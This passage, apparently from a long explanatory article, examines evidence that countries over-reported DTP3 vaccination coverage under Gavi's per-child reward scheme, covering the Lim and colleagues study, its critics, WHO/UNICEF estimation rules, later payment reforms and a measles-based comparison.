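Official coverage also tended to dip in the baseline year. Suppose a country vaccinates 300,000 infants every year but has been reporting 350,000. If it reports the true 300,000 in its baseline year and then goes back to reporting 350,000, it collects $20 for each of the 50,000 extra children it reports, or $1 million in all, without vaccinating one more child. But a ministry that cleaned up its records before joining and later let them deteriorate again would produce the same pattern. Many of the countries showed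 no dip.

The study also tested Gavi's audits. Lim and colleagues calculated their own verification factor for each country by dividing survey coverage by administrative coverage, and compared it with the auditors' factor. The two were negatively correlated. Reports from countries with better audit scores tended to agree less well with the surveys, the opposite of what would be expected if the audits detected over-reporting. Guinea, which scored 95% on its second audit, was among the six countries where the University of Washington reported the widest gaps. The auditors' small samples could have hidden a real relationship between the two factors, but sampling error alone would not be expected to reverse it. The result fits the weakness that Ronveaux and colleagues had acknowledged, that a recount of tally sheets includes recorded doses that nobody gave.

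In *Can we trust the numbers?*, Brieger (2008) asked whether the same problem affected other programmes that funded countries according to results, such as the Global Fund, which pays for work on HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

### Children and dollars

Up to 2006, the governments of the 51 countries reported 13.9 million additional children with DTP3. Lim and colleagues estimated from the surveys that the true number was 7.4 million, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million. WHO and UNICEF's own estimates implied 9.5 million. At $20 a child, the three counts would have earned:

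| Source of the count | Additional children | Value at $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' reports | 13.9 million | $278 million |
| WHO/UNICEF estimates | 9.5 million | $190 million |
| Lim and colleagues' survey estimate | 7.4 million (5.7 to 9.2) | $148 million ($114 to $184 million) |

Gavi had paid $290 million. Lim and colleagues rounded the survey-based value to $150 million and put the difference at $140 million. The payments also exceeded the value of the reported children by $12 million. Payments could differ from reports because, in the investment phase, Gavi paid for children whom countries planned to reach.

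The counts are of additional children, but HealthDay (2008) reported that only 7.4 million children in these countries "were immunized". It also described the $140 million as payment for vaccinations "never given", which goes further than the evidence, since some of the difference could come from survey errors.

Lim and colleagues multiplied survey coverage by United Nations estimates of the number of infants to get the number of children vaccinated. Those estimates can also be wrong. For India in 2004, Roll-Hansen and colleagues found one source with 23.6 million surviving infants and another with 25.7 million, or 9% more. Using the higher number throughout would raise the survey count by 9%, but it would have to rise by 88% to match the reports. An estimate that missed rapid growth in births would distort the result more, because the study measured increases.

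The size of the gap varied greatly between countries:

| Reported increase compared with the survey estimate | Countries |
|---|---|
| Four times as large | 6 |
| More than double | 10 |
| Larger, but less than double | 23 |
| Smaller | 8 |

These groups add up to 47 countries, and the press release does not classify the other four. A country that reported 100,000 additional children when surveys implied 25,000 would have claimed $2 million for an increase worth $500,000. The gaps between reports and surveys were especially wide in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Liberia, Mali, Niger and Pakistan. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, while survey coverage was closer to 50%.

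### Mothers' memory

Gavi welcomed the study, invited Murray to join a task team on data and suspended further ISS payments until the team had reported. But it suggested that surveys might understate coverage because mothers have to remember whether, when and how often their children were vaccinated. Ruth Levine of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, argued in *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring of Immunization* (2008) that the truth probably lay between the reported and surveyed figures, since some mothers forget doses and some health workers record doses they haven't given.

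Lim and colleagues had considered this, drawing on earlier studies with 16 comparisons of mothers' reports with other evidence. Mothers' reports gave lower coverage in five of the comparisons, higher coverage in seven and about the same in four. Mothers often made mistakes, but not consistently in one direction. A second Center for Global Development post, *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), objected that the agreement between successive surveys proved little, because mothers could give the same wrong answer twice.

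Even if mothers forgot vaccinations at a constant rate, that rate would have to be very high to explain the result. If surveys missed one vaccinated child in ten, the true increase would be 7.4 ÷ 0.9, or 8.2 million. For the true increase to reach 13.9 million, surveys would have to miss 47% of vaccinated children. In Malawi, Roll-Hansen and colleagues found that about four children in five had a vaccination card, so even if every mother without one forgot every dose, the survey would understate coverage by at most about 20 points. Cards are scarcer in some other countries, so forgetting could matter more there.

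Mothers' forgetfulness also doesn't easily explain the timing. It might account for a constant gap between the counts, but for the gap to widen after a country joined ISS, mothers would have had to become more forgetful, or lose more cards, at about the same time.

Surveys may also overstate coverage. Interviewers usually question only women, so they can miss orphans and children living with their fathers. These children may also be harder for clinics to reach. In parts of Malawi, more than 11% of children were orphans. Roll-Hansen and colleagues concluded that the real gap might be larger than the study had estimated, so true coverage could be lower than both the reported and surveyed figures.

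WHO and UNICEF stood by their own coverage estimates and had concerns about the new method. But in *Measurement of immunisation coverage*, a 2009 letter to the *Lancet*, Burton, Neil and colleagues agreed on the agencies' behalf that countries should periodically check their reports against surveys.

### Modelled figures

The second Center for Global Development post was more critical of the statistics. It complained that Lim and colleagues had described a complicated method in words, "without offering the reader a single equation", and asked whether a plain comparison of observed figures would have led to the same conclusion. As a test, it proposed grading the surveys by quality, based on their questionnaires and interviewers' manuals. The study's result would be more credible if the gap between surveys and reports grew with survey quality, and less credible if the gap shrank.

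Roll-Hansen and colleagues, who worked out the equation given above, thought the method was sound for years between two surveys. They found some steps unclear, including how Lim and colleagues had adjusted the administrative figures and combined several predictions for the same year. Multiple imputation produced very similar estimates, so the conclusions do not seem to depend on the new method. But this compares one way of filling gaps with another, and it does not show what the observed figures alone would have produced.

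The method uses administrative coverage to predict survey coverage, which probably worked against the study's conclusion. If false marks raised a country's reported coverage in a year without a survey, they would also somewhat raise the estimate of survey coverage, making the gap between the two look smaller than it was.

A more serious weakness is that the method tends to miss sudden improvements after a country's last survey, when it has only earlier surveys and the clinics' reports to work from. In Cambodia, surveys showed a remarkable rise in coverage between 1999 and 2001. Roll-Hansen and colleagues pointed out that the model would have missed this rise without the surveys from 2001 onwards. Burkina Faso had no survey data between 2003 and 2006, and its official coverage rose above the model's plausible range. The government may have exaggerated coverage, or its clinics may have reached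 more children than the model estimated.

A lack of later surveys could have affected the finding that over-reporting grew with time in ISS. The effect was significant only in the sixth and seventh years of participation. For the earliest members, those years came at the end of the study period, when later surveys were least likely to exist. If ISS had raised coverage quickly in those years, some of the increase might have appeared in the model as over-reporting. Roll-Hansen and colleagues recognised the problem but still judged the difference between the two counts to be real, partly because it was so large. Even WHO and UNICEF's estimates, which allowed for local knowledge of events in each programme, were 4.4 million children lower than the governments' reports.

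### How much Gavi overpaid

In January 2009 Gavi published its own calculation. It estimated that it might have overpaid eight countries by $30 million to $40 million in total, about a quarter of the study's figure. About $33 million of this was for a single country, which had so far received only half of it. Gavi's staff had gone through the 51 countries with WHO and sorted them as follows:

| Gavi's assessment | Countries |
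|---|---|
| Reports similar to WHO/UNICEF estimates, or within the study's margin of error, or no rewards received | 35 |
| Rewards lower than WHO/UNICEF estimates would have justified | 3 |
| Reward consistent with an estimate that WHO and UNICEF later lowered | 1 |
| Possible overpayment | 8 |
| Still under review | 4 |

Gavi objected that Lim and colleagues had treated investment grants and rewards as the same thing, and Roll-Hansen and colleagues agreed that this was a mistake. In the earlier invented example, Gavi granted a country $500,000 because it planned to reach 25,000 additional infants. If the country reached only 10,000 and reported that number accurately, the study's method would still count $300,000 as overpayment, although the gap came from a missed target and not from false reporting.

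Gavi's figure covers only rewards, so it leaves out much of the over-reporting. A government that doubled its count but never received a reward would be counted among the 35 countries without a problem. Gavi also measured overpayment against WHO/UNICEF estimates, which put the increase in vaccinated children 2.1 million higher than the study did. If those estimates are right, $30 million to $40 million is a reasonable estimate of the rewards that depended on inflated counts, but it is little help in judging how many of the reported children the clinics had vaccinated. The $140 million is the amount by which Gavi's spending exceeded $20 for each additional child in the surveys, whatever the reason.

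Roll-Hansen and colleagues rejected Gavi's complaint that the study had ignored uncertainty, because Lim and colleagues gave intervals for the totals. The figures for single countries were less certain, and the study gave their intervals only in an online appendix. The study listed Sudan as having over-reported. Sudan had claimed 265,951 additional children, but the survey-based interval ran from a fall of 203,611 to a rise of 453,767. The claim was well inside that range, so the surveys gave no grounds for saying Sudan had exaggerated. The study also left out Madagascar, which had received a little over $3 million from ISS, without explaining why.

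### False marks, bad records or both

Lim said in the University of Washington's press release, "We don't know exactly why there is such a striking gap." He suggested poor recording in clinics and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets as possible causes. He was confident, though, that the gaps began to widen when Gavi started funding the countries. Murray said that paying for performance creates an incentive to over-report "either intentionally or unintentionally". David Bishai of the Johns Hopkins School of Public Health called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive" in a commentary published with the study, HealthDay reported. He warned against an inquisition that would take staff away from vaccinating children, and wanted researchers to find out why the reports and surveys disagreed.

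Dishonesty also does not easily explain the eight countries that under-reported, because a ministry that understood the payments and wanted the money would not report fewer children than it had vaccinated. The second Center for Global Development post offered two other explanations. Honest officials might have had too few staff and too little training to count correctly, or both the reports and the surveys might contain very large errors. Similarly, for 2004 India reported coverage of 87% to WHO and UNICEF but 63.6% to Gavi, the organisation that was paying.

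Random errors alone would not produce this pattern. If each country's reported increase had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the chance of 39 or more overstatements among 47 countries would be less than one in 300,000. Some common cause pushed the reports above the survey estimates, though it need not have been fraud. The eight exceptions would be expected if the records had a general upward bias and also contained many ordinary mistakes.

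Roll-Hansen and colleagues looked for the causes of over-reporting in Uganda, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia, where the study had identified some. In July and August 2009 they spent one to two weeks in each country, interviewing officials and health workers. In Mozambique, some clinics collected children's vaccination cards on arrival and counted them before a nurse had decided whether each child needed a dose. Others filled in their tally sheets from memory at the end of the month. When a late delivery of gas stopped the refrigerators and spoiled the vaccine, staff might report doses they had not given because they wanted to hide the waste, a motive unrelated to Gavi's $20.

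Some errors arose because children were vaccinated across a border. Vaccination is free in Malawi, and many mothers from Mozambique take their children there. Malawian clinics count these children, but a survey of Malawian households does not include them. The six Malawian districts with the widest gaps between clinic figures and a 2006 survey all lay on the border with Mozambique.

Most of these practices could have existed before 2000. They help explain why reports exceeded surveys, but not why the gap grew after countries joined ISS, unless something made them more common. ISS might have done so by raising the pressure to reach targets, even if nobody in a clinic knew about the reward. It could also have raised the count without any dishonesty. Suppose clinics give 350,000 third doses every year, but a fifth of their reports never reach the ministry, which therefore counts 280,000. If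 the ministry spends its ISS money on training and transport and halves the losses, it will count 315,000. It will earn $700,000 for the extra 35,000 doses, at $20 each, although a survey would show no increase. Lim and colleagues' regression would attribute the wider gap to ISS whether those doses were real or invented by health workers.

Better paperwork can raise the count only up to the number of doses clinics actually gave, so it cannot by itself explain why official coverage in Niger and Mali was about twice survey coverage. An outdated census could explain that gap only if it had missed half of each country's infants.

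## New payment rules and corrected estimates, 2009 to 2017

Gavi set up its data task team in 2008, before the *Lancet* published the study by Lim and colleagues that December. According to an evaluation commissioned in 2007, some ISS countries might have been over-reporting or under-reporting, and Gavi had asked the Swiss Tropical Institute to look into how these countries collected their data. After the study appeared, the team had a much larger discrepancy to explain, while governments waited for the payments that Gavi had suspended.

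The team worked until March 2009. By Gavi's account, its members agreed that no single method is a gold standard for measuring the results of aid, and they recommended resuming payments as soon as possible. They also advised Gavi to calculate rewards from the yearly coverage estimates made by WHO and UNICEF. Gavi described this as continuing its existing practice, but it had used those estimates for monitoring, not for calculating rewards.

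WHO and UNICEF were both on Gavi's list of team members, so they contributed to advice to use their own figures. The list also included IHME, which had produced the main alternative estimates. Lim and colleagues had found that the WHO/UNICEF estimates were also too high, though by less than the governments' reports. Basing payments on the WHO/UNICEF estimates would have closed about two-thirds of the gap between the reports and the surveys.

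In early March Gavi lifted the suspension for all but seven countries. It had first identified discrepancies in 12, the same number as the possible overpayments and unresolved cases in its January review. It removed five from the list because they had improved their data collection enough to prevent major discrepancies in future. A country could meet that condition even if it had not earned its past rewards. Gavi's Board noted that all payments to the remaining seven had followed the programme's design, and that nobody had found misuse of the money. Both statements could be true even if a government had inflated its count, because the programme was designed to pay for reported children.

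### Rewarding the share of children reached

The task team also wanted Gavi to base rewards on both the proportion of children immunised and their number. ISS had paid only for the number, which favoured countries with growing populations. The invented country that kept coverage at 72% while its number of infants grew by 3% earned $216,000 under ISS. If half of its reward had depended on a rise in coverage, it would have earned $108,000. A country with falling births and rising coverage, which earned nothing under ISS, would have received a payment.

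If Gavi pays for the proportion of infants vaccinated, a ministry gains when the estimated number of infants is too low. For example, if clinics give 360,000 third doses, coverage is 72% with an estimate of 500,000 infants and 75% with 480,000. This problem did not arise under ISS, which paid for the number of children reported. Gavi could limit it by using coverage estimates corrected with surveys, so the advice to pay for proportions depended on the quality of the WHO/UNICEF estimates.

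### How WHO and UNICEF estimate coverage

The joint WHO and UNICEF estimates grew out of a 1998 internal review, which found that vaccination coverage seemed to be falling worldwide. The apparent drop arose because India, Indonesia and Bangladesh, which have very many births, had switched from reporting clinic totals to reporting survey results, which were lower. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage* also describes a check of the reports for 1991 to 1996. A quarter of the expected reports were missing, and 17% differed meaningfully from other sources, mainly household surveys. WHO's advisers recommended investing in better figures, and the two agencies reviewed the data for every year since 1980.

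A working group of WHO and UNICEF staff now revises the whole series of coverage estimates each year, one country and one vaccine at a time. In *WHO and UNICEF estimates of national infant immunization coverage*, Burton, Monasch and colleagues (2009) set out the group's rules and admitted that it had "no theoretical foundation" for choosing them. The group had applied the rules by hand, sometimes inconsistently. In *A Formal Representation of the WHO and UNICEF Estimates of National Immunization Coverage*, Burton, Kowalski and colleagues (2012) rewrote them as logical statements that a computer program can apply. The group first used the program in May 2010, and it can still override a rule if it records a reason.

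The group first discards reported coverage as implausible if it exceeds 100% or jumps by more than 10 points from one year to the next without an explanation, such as a vaccine shortage. It fills the gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring years. It also ignores surveys that include fewer than 300 children or do not represent the whole country.

Next the group compares reports with surveys. Where the two agree to within 10 points, it uses the government's figure. Where they differ by more, it uses the survey, on the ground that administrative coverage often suffers from bad population figures and survey coverage does not. It never averages the two. These comparisons then determine the estimates for the years without a survey:

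| Evidence | WHO/UNICEF estimate |
|---|---|
| Government reports only, with no survey in any year | The report |
| Report and survey within 10 points of each other | The report |
| Report and survey more than 10 points apart | The survey |
| Year between two surveys that both support the reports | The report |
| Year between two surveys, at least one of which contradicts the reports | The report, adjusted to fit the estimates for the two survey years |
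| Year after the latest survey, which supported the reports | The report |
| Year after the latest survey, which contradicted the reports | Usually the report, adjusted by the gap found in the survey year |

Finally, the group checks that the figures for different vaccines and doses are consistent. For example, if a country's figures show more children with a third dose than with a first, which is impossible, the group recalculates the first-dose figure.

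### Adjusting for memory

Before comparing a survey with a report, the group often changes the survey result. It assumes that a mother without a vaccination card is more likely to remember that her child had a vaccine than how many doses the child had. It therefore trusts her memory of the first dose and estimates the third from children with cards:

**adjusted DTP3 = DTP3 on cards + (DTP1 from cards or memory − DTP1 on cards) × (DTP3 on cards ÷ DTP1 on cards)**

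Suppose cards show a first dose for 50% of the children in a survey and a third dose for 40%. Mothers without cards report a first dose for another 30% of the children, but a third dose for only 8%. The survey's figure for DTP3 is therefore 48%. Among children with cards, four in five who started the series finished it, so the group assumes the same for children without cards and estimates 40 + 30 × 0.8, or 64%.

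The adjustment can change which source the group uses. If the government had reported 72%, the unadjusted survey would have contradicted it and the estimate would be 48%. The adjusted survey is within 10 points of the government's figure, so the estimate would be 72%. In *Description of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage* (2021), which describes the method step by step, Brown, Danovaro-Holliday and Gacic-Dobo acknowledge that families who keep cards differ from those who don't. If families without cards are also less likely to return for the third dose, the adjusted figure is too high.

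### One survey and four years of reports

In an invented country, 500,000 infants survive their first year each year. For 2004, the government reports 70% coverage and a survey finds 66%, so the WHO/UNICEF estimate is 70%. The government then reports higher coverage each year, and nobody conducts another survey until 2009. That survey covers children aged 12 to 23 months, so the WHO/UNICEF group enters the result under 2008 to reflect coverage of infants. The survey finds 68%, while the government had reported 88% for 2008.

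| Year | Government report | Survey | Estimate before the second survey | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 70% | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| 2005 | 74% | | 74% | 69% |
| 2006 | 79% | | 79% | 69% |
| 2007 | 83% | | 83% | 68% |
| 2008 | 88% | 68% | 88% | 68% |

The last column follows the formula in Burton's program *wuenic_ver_3.pl* (2011). The correction is zero in 2004, when the group accepted the report, and 20 points in 2008. It grows evenly between those years, so the program subtracts 5 points from the report for 2005, 10 for 2006 and 15 for 2007. With the correction, the reported rise of 18 points from 2004 to 2008 becomes a fall of 2 points.

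Suppose a donor pays $20 for each infant above the previous year's count. The government's count rises from 350,000 to 440,000 over four years, which earns it $1.8 million. The donor would pay the same amount using the WHO/UNICEF estimates, because they match the government's reports until the second survey. By the time the revised estimates show that coverage has not risen, the donor has made all four payments, so using the estimates saves money only after a survey has contradicted the reports.

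Even then, the correction applies to the level of coverage, not its later growth. If the government reports 90% for 2009, the program subtracts the same 20 points and estimates 70%. Coverage appears to have risen by 2 points since 2008, which is worth $200,000 in rewards. If clinics produced the whole increase by adding false marks, the estimate would still include it until the next survey.

The filter for sudden jumps wouldn't flag this government's figures, because the government never raised its reported coverage by more than 5 points in a year. Someone who wanted to inflate coverage without attracting attention would do it gradually.

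### The ten-point rule

A government can over-report coverage by almost 10 points without a survey changing its estimate. In a country with 500,000 infants, a government that switches from accurate reporting to over-reporting by 9 points adds 45,000 children to its count, worth $900,000 at $20 each. Over-reporting by more can lower the estimate. If the survey finds 70%, a report of 79% gives an estimate of 79%, but a report of 81% gives an estimate of 70%.

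Governments usually report before they know what a survey will find, which makes the rule hard to exploit in advance. But according to Brown and colleagues, governments may revise earlier years' figures at any time by writing to WHO or UNICEF. In the invented country, the ministry could lower its 2008 figure from 88% to 77% after seeing the survey, and the automatic test would then accept 77% instead of 68%. The working group could overrule the result if it noticed.

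The margin matters most where coverage is high. A report of 95% and a survey of 86% count as agreement, but the report implies that 5% of children are unprotected and the survey implies 14%, nearly three times as many. Brown and colleagues recognised this problem and wrote that WHO and UNICEF were working on a threshold that changes with coverage. They also wanted to limit how long an old survey counts. Under the rules they describe, a 2005 survey could still affect the estimate for 2018.

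*Measuring routine childhood vaccination coverage in 204 countries and territories, 1980–2019* criticises the agencies for correcting reports only when a survey for the same country, vaccine and year differs by 10 points or more. That describes the test accurately, although the correction then carries over to years without surveys. *Global, regional, and national trends in routine childhood vaccination coverage*, a later study from the same research programme, adds that the rules can produce flat or erratic trends where data are scarce.

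### Judgement and uncertainty

Burton, Kowalski and colleagues compared 3,864 WHO/UNICEF coverage estimates with those of Lim and colleagues for the same country, vaccine and year. The WHO/UNICEF estimate was within Lim and colleagues' 95% uncertainty interval in 77% of cases. Lim and colleagues' estimates were a median of 5 percentage points lower. Some of the largest differences arose because the two teams had accepted different surveys. For Equatorial Guinea in 1990, WHO and UNICEF relied on surveys that Lim and colleagues had excluded, and estimated coverage at 77%, compared with Lim and colleagues' 12.5%.

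For Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide, WHO and UNICEF estimated coverage at 23%, while Lim and colleagues estimated it at 89.4%. Local knowledge improved the WHO/UNICEF estimate, because the working group knew why reported coverage had collapsed and accepted the fall. The statistical model used by Lim and colleagues showed no effect of the genocide.

The local knowledge comes mainly from managers of national immunisation programmes and from WHO and UNICEF staff. The agencies also send each government a draft of its estimates for comment, and revise it if the comments persuade them. The managers know about vaccine shortages and strikes that outsiders would not, but they also have an interest in the result, especially if Gavi's payments depend on it. Gavi has paid part of the cost of producing the estimates since 2011, though Brown and colleagues write that the funders have not taken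 part in producing them. The estimates are therefore more independent than administrative coverage but less so than a household survey.

Lim and colleagues gave a range for each estimate, but WHO and UNICEF publish a single figure. In 2009 Burton and colleagues guessed that any estimate could be wrong by at least 3 points and perhaps by as much as 20. In 2012 the agencies added a grade of confidence from one to three, based on three checks:

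- whether the estimate agrees with the government's report;
- whether it is close to the coverage obtained by dividing the reported number of vaccinated children by the United Nations estimate of infants;
- whether it is close to a survey from within two years.

An estimate gets a three if it passes all three checks and a one if it fails any of them. The second check uses the same dose count as the government's report, so it can detect census errors but not falsely recorded doses. An estimate with no recent survey can get a two on the government's data alone. The grade is therefore only of limited help to a donor deciding whether a rise in coverage is real.

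### Performance payments from 2012

In 2012 Gavi began replacing ISS with performance payments that formed part of its grants for strengthening health systems. The payments depended on a country's DTP3 coverage at the start, as Harris described:

| DTP3 coverage at the start | Fixed payment, as a share of the possible total | Payment for results |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 20% | 40% for maintaining or raising coverage, and 40% for ensuring that 90% of districts have at least 80% coverage |
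| 70% to 90% | 40% | $20 for each additional child with DTP3, and $20 for each additional child with a first measles dose |
| Below 70% | 60% | The same two payments of $20 |

Gavi added measles because outbreaks are a classic sign that routine vaccination is missing children. A government could now earn $40 for a child who received both vaccines. An honest programme was more likely to cover its costs than under ISS, although it also had to pay for giving the measles dose. If a clinic invented both doses, the government earned $40 without paying to vaccinate the child. The fixed payments made poorer performers less dependent on their results, but they did not reduce the amount earned for each additional reported dose.

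Countries with the highest coverage received no payment per child, which removed the reward for population growth. But their district payment depended on district coverage figures, which are especially hard to verify because national surveys are too small to measure most districts. These countries would have to rely on administrative data instead. An official whose district stood at 78% would know that reaching 80% could help win the payment.

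Gavi did not fully adopt the task team's advice on data. Harris wrote that Gavi still preferred national figures. It verified them with the WHO/UNICEF estimates, and with independent surveys where reliable data were particularly hard to get. In 2014 Gavi tightened the requirements, so that a country had to meet its performance goals and also satisfy checks based on the WHO/UNICEF estimates, independent assessments of its administrative data, and periodic household surveys. Fan and McQueston (2014) welcomed the change in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, published by the Center for Global Development, and cited experience from a World Bank health fund as evidence that independent verification need not be very expensive.

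Requiring household surveys was an improvement on the Data Quality Audit. But Gavi paid yearly, and a periodic survey could show only some years later whether the payments had been justified.

### Paying on surveys from the start

The Salud Mesoamérica Initiative, which began around 2010, tied its payments to independent surveys from the start. The Inter-American Development Bank ran it in the poorest areas of Central America and the Mexican state of Chiapas, with money from the Gates Foundation, the Carlos Slim Foundation and the Spanish government. Participating governments also contributed their own money, and those that met their agreed targets got half of their contribution back to spend on health as they chose. IHME measured the results by surveying households and health facilities.

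The incentive to invent doses was therefore much weaker than under ISS. The trade-off was that the programme was smaller and paid less often than Gavi, which was paying dozens of countries every year.

If a programme sets a target and true coverage is exactly at that target, a survey will find it below the target about half the time, and the government may lose its payment because of sampling error. Under ISS, a clinic's honest count had no sampling error. A donor that pays on surveys can reduce this risk with larger samples or by accepting results slightly below the target, but larger samples cost more, and accepting lower results also rewards some governments that fell short.

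### Governments that revised their figures

Surveys can also help a government when no payment depends on them. Anuradha Gupta, then Gavi's deputy chief executive, described several countries whose leaders responded to lower figures. A 2012 survey in Ethiopia found lower coverage than earlier estimates. In the Afar region, where many families move with their herds, 8.6% of children aged one to two had received all their routine vaccinations. The government increased the number of health centres and outreach workers, and began monthly outreach and home visits for herding communities.

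Ethiopia's government had better evidence on vaccination coverage in 2012 than before. According to *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*, the country's 2012 vaccination survey used strict random sampling, unlike the surveys of 2001 and 2007.

Gupta also spoke to the president of Chad, where only 22% of children received all the basic vaccines. She wrote that political leaders in several countries were still receiving data that hid such shortfalls. Once the president knew the figure, he started regular meetings on improving immunisation. This is evidence that he gave the problem more attention, but not that clinics vaccinated more children. DTP3 coverage would also be higher than 22%, because that figure counts only children who received every basic vaccine. Gupta had an interest in these accounts, since Gavi was supporting the countries and wanted its work on data to succeed.

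In Nigeria the government's official coverage figure fell from 70% for 2014 to 33% for 2017, after a national survey in 2016–17. Clinics were still over-reporting, but the government no longer adopted their figures as its own. The 33% figure may have been too low, since both a later survey and the WHO/UNICEF estimate for 2017 were well above it.

According to Gupta, Nigeria also adopted a new strategy that rewarded states that reported honestly and imposed sanctions on those that did not, so that accuracy counted for more than being close to a target. This reverses the incentive under ISS, where a government lost money if it corrected an inflated count. To apply the strategy, the federal government must compare each state's report with a figure that does not come from the state's own clinics.

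India revised its whole series of national coverage estimates. The earlier estimates had relied largely on administrative coverage and showed large, implausible swings. In 2015 Bhatnagar and colleagues applied the WHO/UNICEF rules to 17 states and found a steadier rise in DTP3 coverage, from 59% for children born in 1999 to 83% for those born in 2013. Their national estimates tended to be lower than the administrative figures. The government used the results in its July 2015 report to WHO and UNICEF.

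The Indian review team also discarded the 2005–06 National Family Health Survey for every state because of concerns about how interviewers had recorded vaccination histories. It had no survey for some years, and filled 35% of its DTP3 estimates from neighbouring years. The team included staff of the national immunisation programme, so India's corrected figures were not fully independent, even though they were lower than the clinics' reports.

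## Tests of whether payment caused the over-reporting, 2014 to 2019

Gavi changed its payment rules before anyone had established why reported coverage was too high. Lim and colleagues had found that the gap between reported and surveyed coverage widened after countries joined ISS, but they had studied only DTP3, the vaccine on which payments were based. If a ministry's records had deteriorated for every vaccine in the same years, their regression would have given the same result. To test whether payment was the cause, researchers also needed to look at a vaccine that did not affect payments.

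### What each explanation predicts

Gavi's payment of $20 per child may have led staff to report falsely. Staff may also inflate DTP3 coverage without being paid to, because supervisors, ministers and donors judge programmes by it. Official coverage was already well above survey coverage during UNICEF's immunisation drive of the 1980s, which paid nothing per child. Ordinary faults in clinic data, such as double counting and outdated census figures, could also explain a gap. These faults existed long before 2000 and should inflate reported coverage for every vaccine.

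| Explanation | DTP3 gap before 2000 | Change in the DTP3 gap after 2000 | DTP3 compared with other vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per child | No prediction | Widens | Widens more for DTP3 |
| Attention to DTP3 | Already large | Widens only if attention grows | Larger for DTP3, even where nobody pays |
| Weak records and population figures | Already large | No reason to change in 2000 in particular | Similar for all vaccines |

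Several causes can operate at once, so a study can at best show how much each contributes. Payment and attention from Gavi are especially hard to separate, because a ministry that joined ISS gained both a financial reason to inflate its DTP3 figure and a donor that looked at that figure every year.

### Measles vaccine as a comparison

Sandefur and Glassman used measles vaccine as the comparison in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, a 2014 Center for Global Development working paper published in the *Journal of Development Studies* in 2015. They matched 91 household surveys in 41 African countries, from before and after 2000, with WHO's coverage figures for the same countries.

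Gavi's ISS payments did not depend on measles doses. Countries record measles doses on the same forms and reports as DTP3, and use the same population estimates to calculate coverage for both. Lost reports and outdated censuses should therefore distort the figures for the two vaccines by similar amounts. If the gap between reported and surveyed coverage widened more for DTP3 than for measles, the extra widening must have a cause that affects only DTP3.

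Invented figures for a group of countries show how the comparison works:

| Vaccine and period | Official coverage | Survey coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTP3 before 2000 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| DTP3 after 2000 | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Measles before 2000 | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Measles after 2000 | 72% | 60% | 12 points |

Official DTP3 coverage rose by 15 points, while coverage measured by household surveys rose by 8, so the gap between them widened by 7 points. The same gap for measles vaccination, which had no per-child payment, widened by 4 points over the same period. Subtracting the measles increase leaves 3 points of additional over-reporting specific to DTP3.

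In slides presenting the study, Sandefur and Glassman gave the results for the real countries:

| Comparison | Estimate | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|
| Official DTP3 coverage after 2000, against before | 13% higher | Nothing |
| That increase in official figures, against surveys | 4.6% more | Real increases in vaccination |
| That widening of the gap for DTP3, against measles | 2.3% more | Faults that affect both vaccines |
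| The same comparison, using changes in coverage instead of levels | 4.5% more | Lasting differences between countries |

These figures are probably in percentage points, because the same slides give a 15.3-point rise in school enrolment as 15%. The 13-point rise in official coverage is not evidence of over-reporting, since clinics may have vaccinated more children. Official coverage rose 4.6 points more than coverage in the surveys. Comparing DTP3 with measles removes about half of that difference, so official measles coverage must also have risen relative to the surveys, by about 2.3 points, although ministries earned nothing from measles reports.

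The last comparison uses this equation:

**change in official coverage = a + b × (change in survey coverage) + c (if after 2000) + d (if the vaccine is DTP3) + e (if both) + error**

The term b measures how closely official figures follow the surveys. The term c covers anything that sped up official growth for both vaccines after 2000, such as a better reporting system, and d covers any lasting difference between the DTP3 and measles trends. The term e is the extra growth in official DTP3 coverage after 2000 that neither the surveys nor the measles trend explains. Sandefur and Glassman estimated it at 4.5 points. Using changes rather than levels matters because the countries surveyed before 2000 were not necessarily those surveyed afterwards. If countries that habitually exaggerated had more surveys in the later period, a comparison of levels would show a growing gap even if no country had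 changed its habits.

The slides describe the 4.5 points as growth per year, which is hard to reconcile with the average difference of 2.3 points in the comparison of levels. At that rate, the DTP3 gap would grow by 18 points more than the measles gap in four years. The figure makes more sense as the change from one survey to the next, usually several years apart, which is how the same study measured changes in school enrolment. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a Center for Global Development blog post on the research, puts the bias at about 5% of coverage. So the effect on African DTP3 figures was probably between 2 and 5 points.

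### Weaknesses of the measles comparison

An effect of 2 to 5 points is small enough for other influences to matter, and the slides give no margins of error for the vaccination estimates. Some features of the study would make the effect of payment look smaller than it was, because they mixed unpaid countries and years with paid ones. Sandefur and Glassman used 2000 as the dividing line for every country, although countries joined ISS at different times and could not earn rewards until about their third year. They also included Gabon, whose income was too high to qualify for Gavi support.

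Other influences could have exaggerated the effect. One is sampling error in the surveys, which tends to push b below 1. The equation then predicts a smaller rise in official coverage than the surveys show. In the study's equation for school enrolment, b was 0.72. Suppose b was the same for vaccination, and real DTP3 coverage rose by 5 points more than real measles coverage after 2000. The equation would predict only 3.6 of those points in the official figures, and the other 1.4 would appear as over-reporting.

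Measles campaigns are another possible source of error. In a campaign, teams vaccinate all the children in an area within a few days, and routine clinic reports should not include those doses. If mothers told interviewers about campaign doses, measles coverage would rise in the surveys but not in the clinic reports, which would shrink the gap between the two and make DTP3 look worse by comparison. An international initiative to fund measles vaccination began in 2001, so this could have happened while ISS was growing.

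Lim and colleagues' regression used each country's own joining date but had no unpaid vaccine for comparison. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence of a payment effect than either study alone. They agree only on the direction of the effect, though, and the measles comparison suggests that Lim and colleagues' method attributes too much of the widening gap to ISS.

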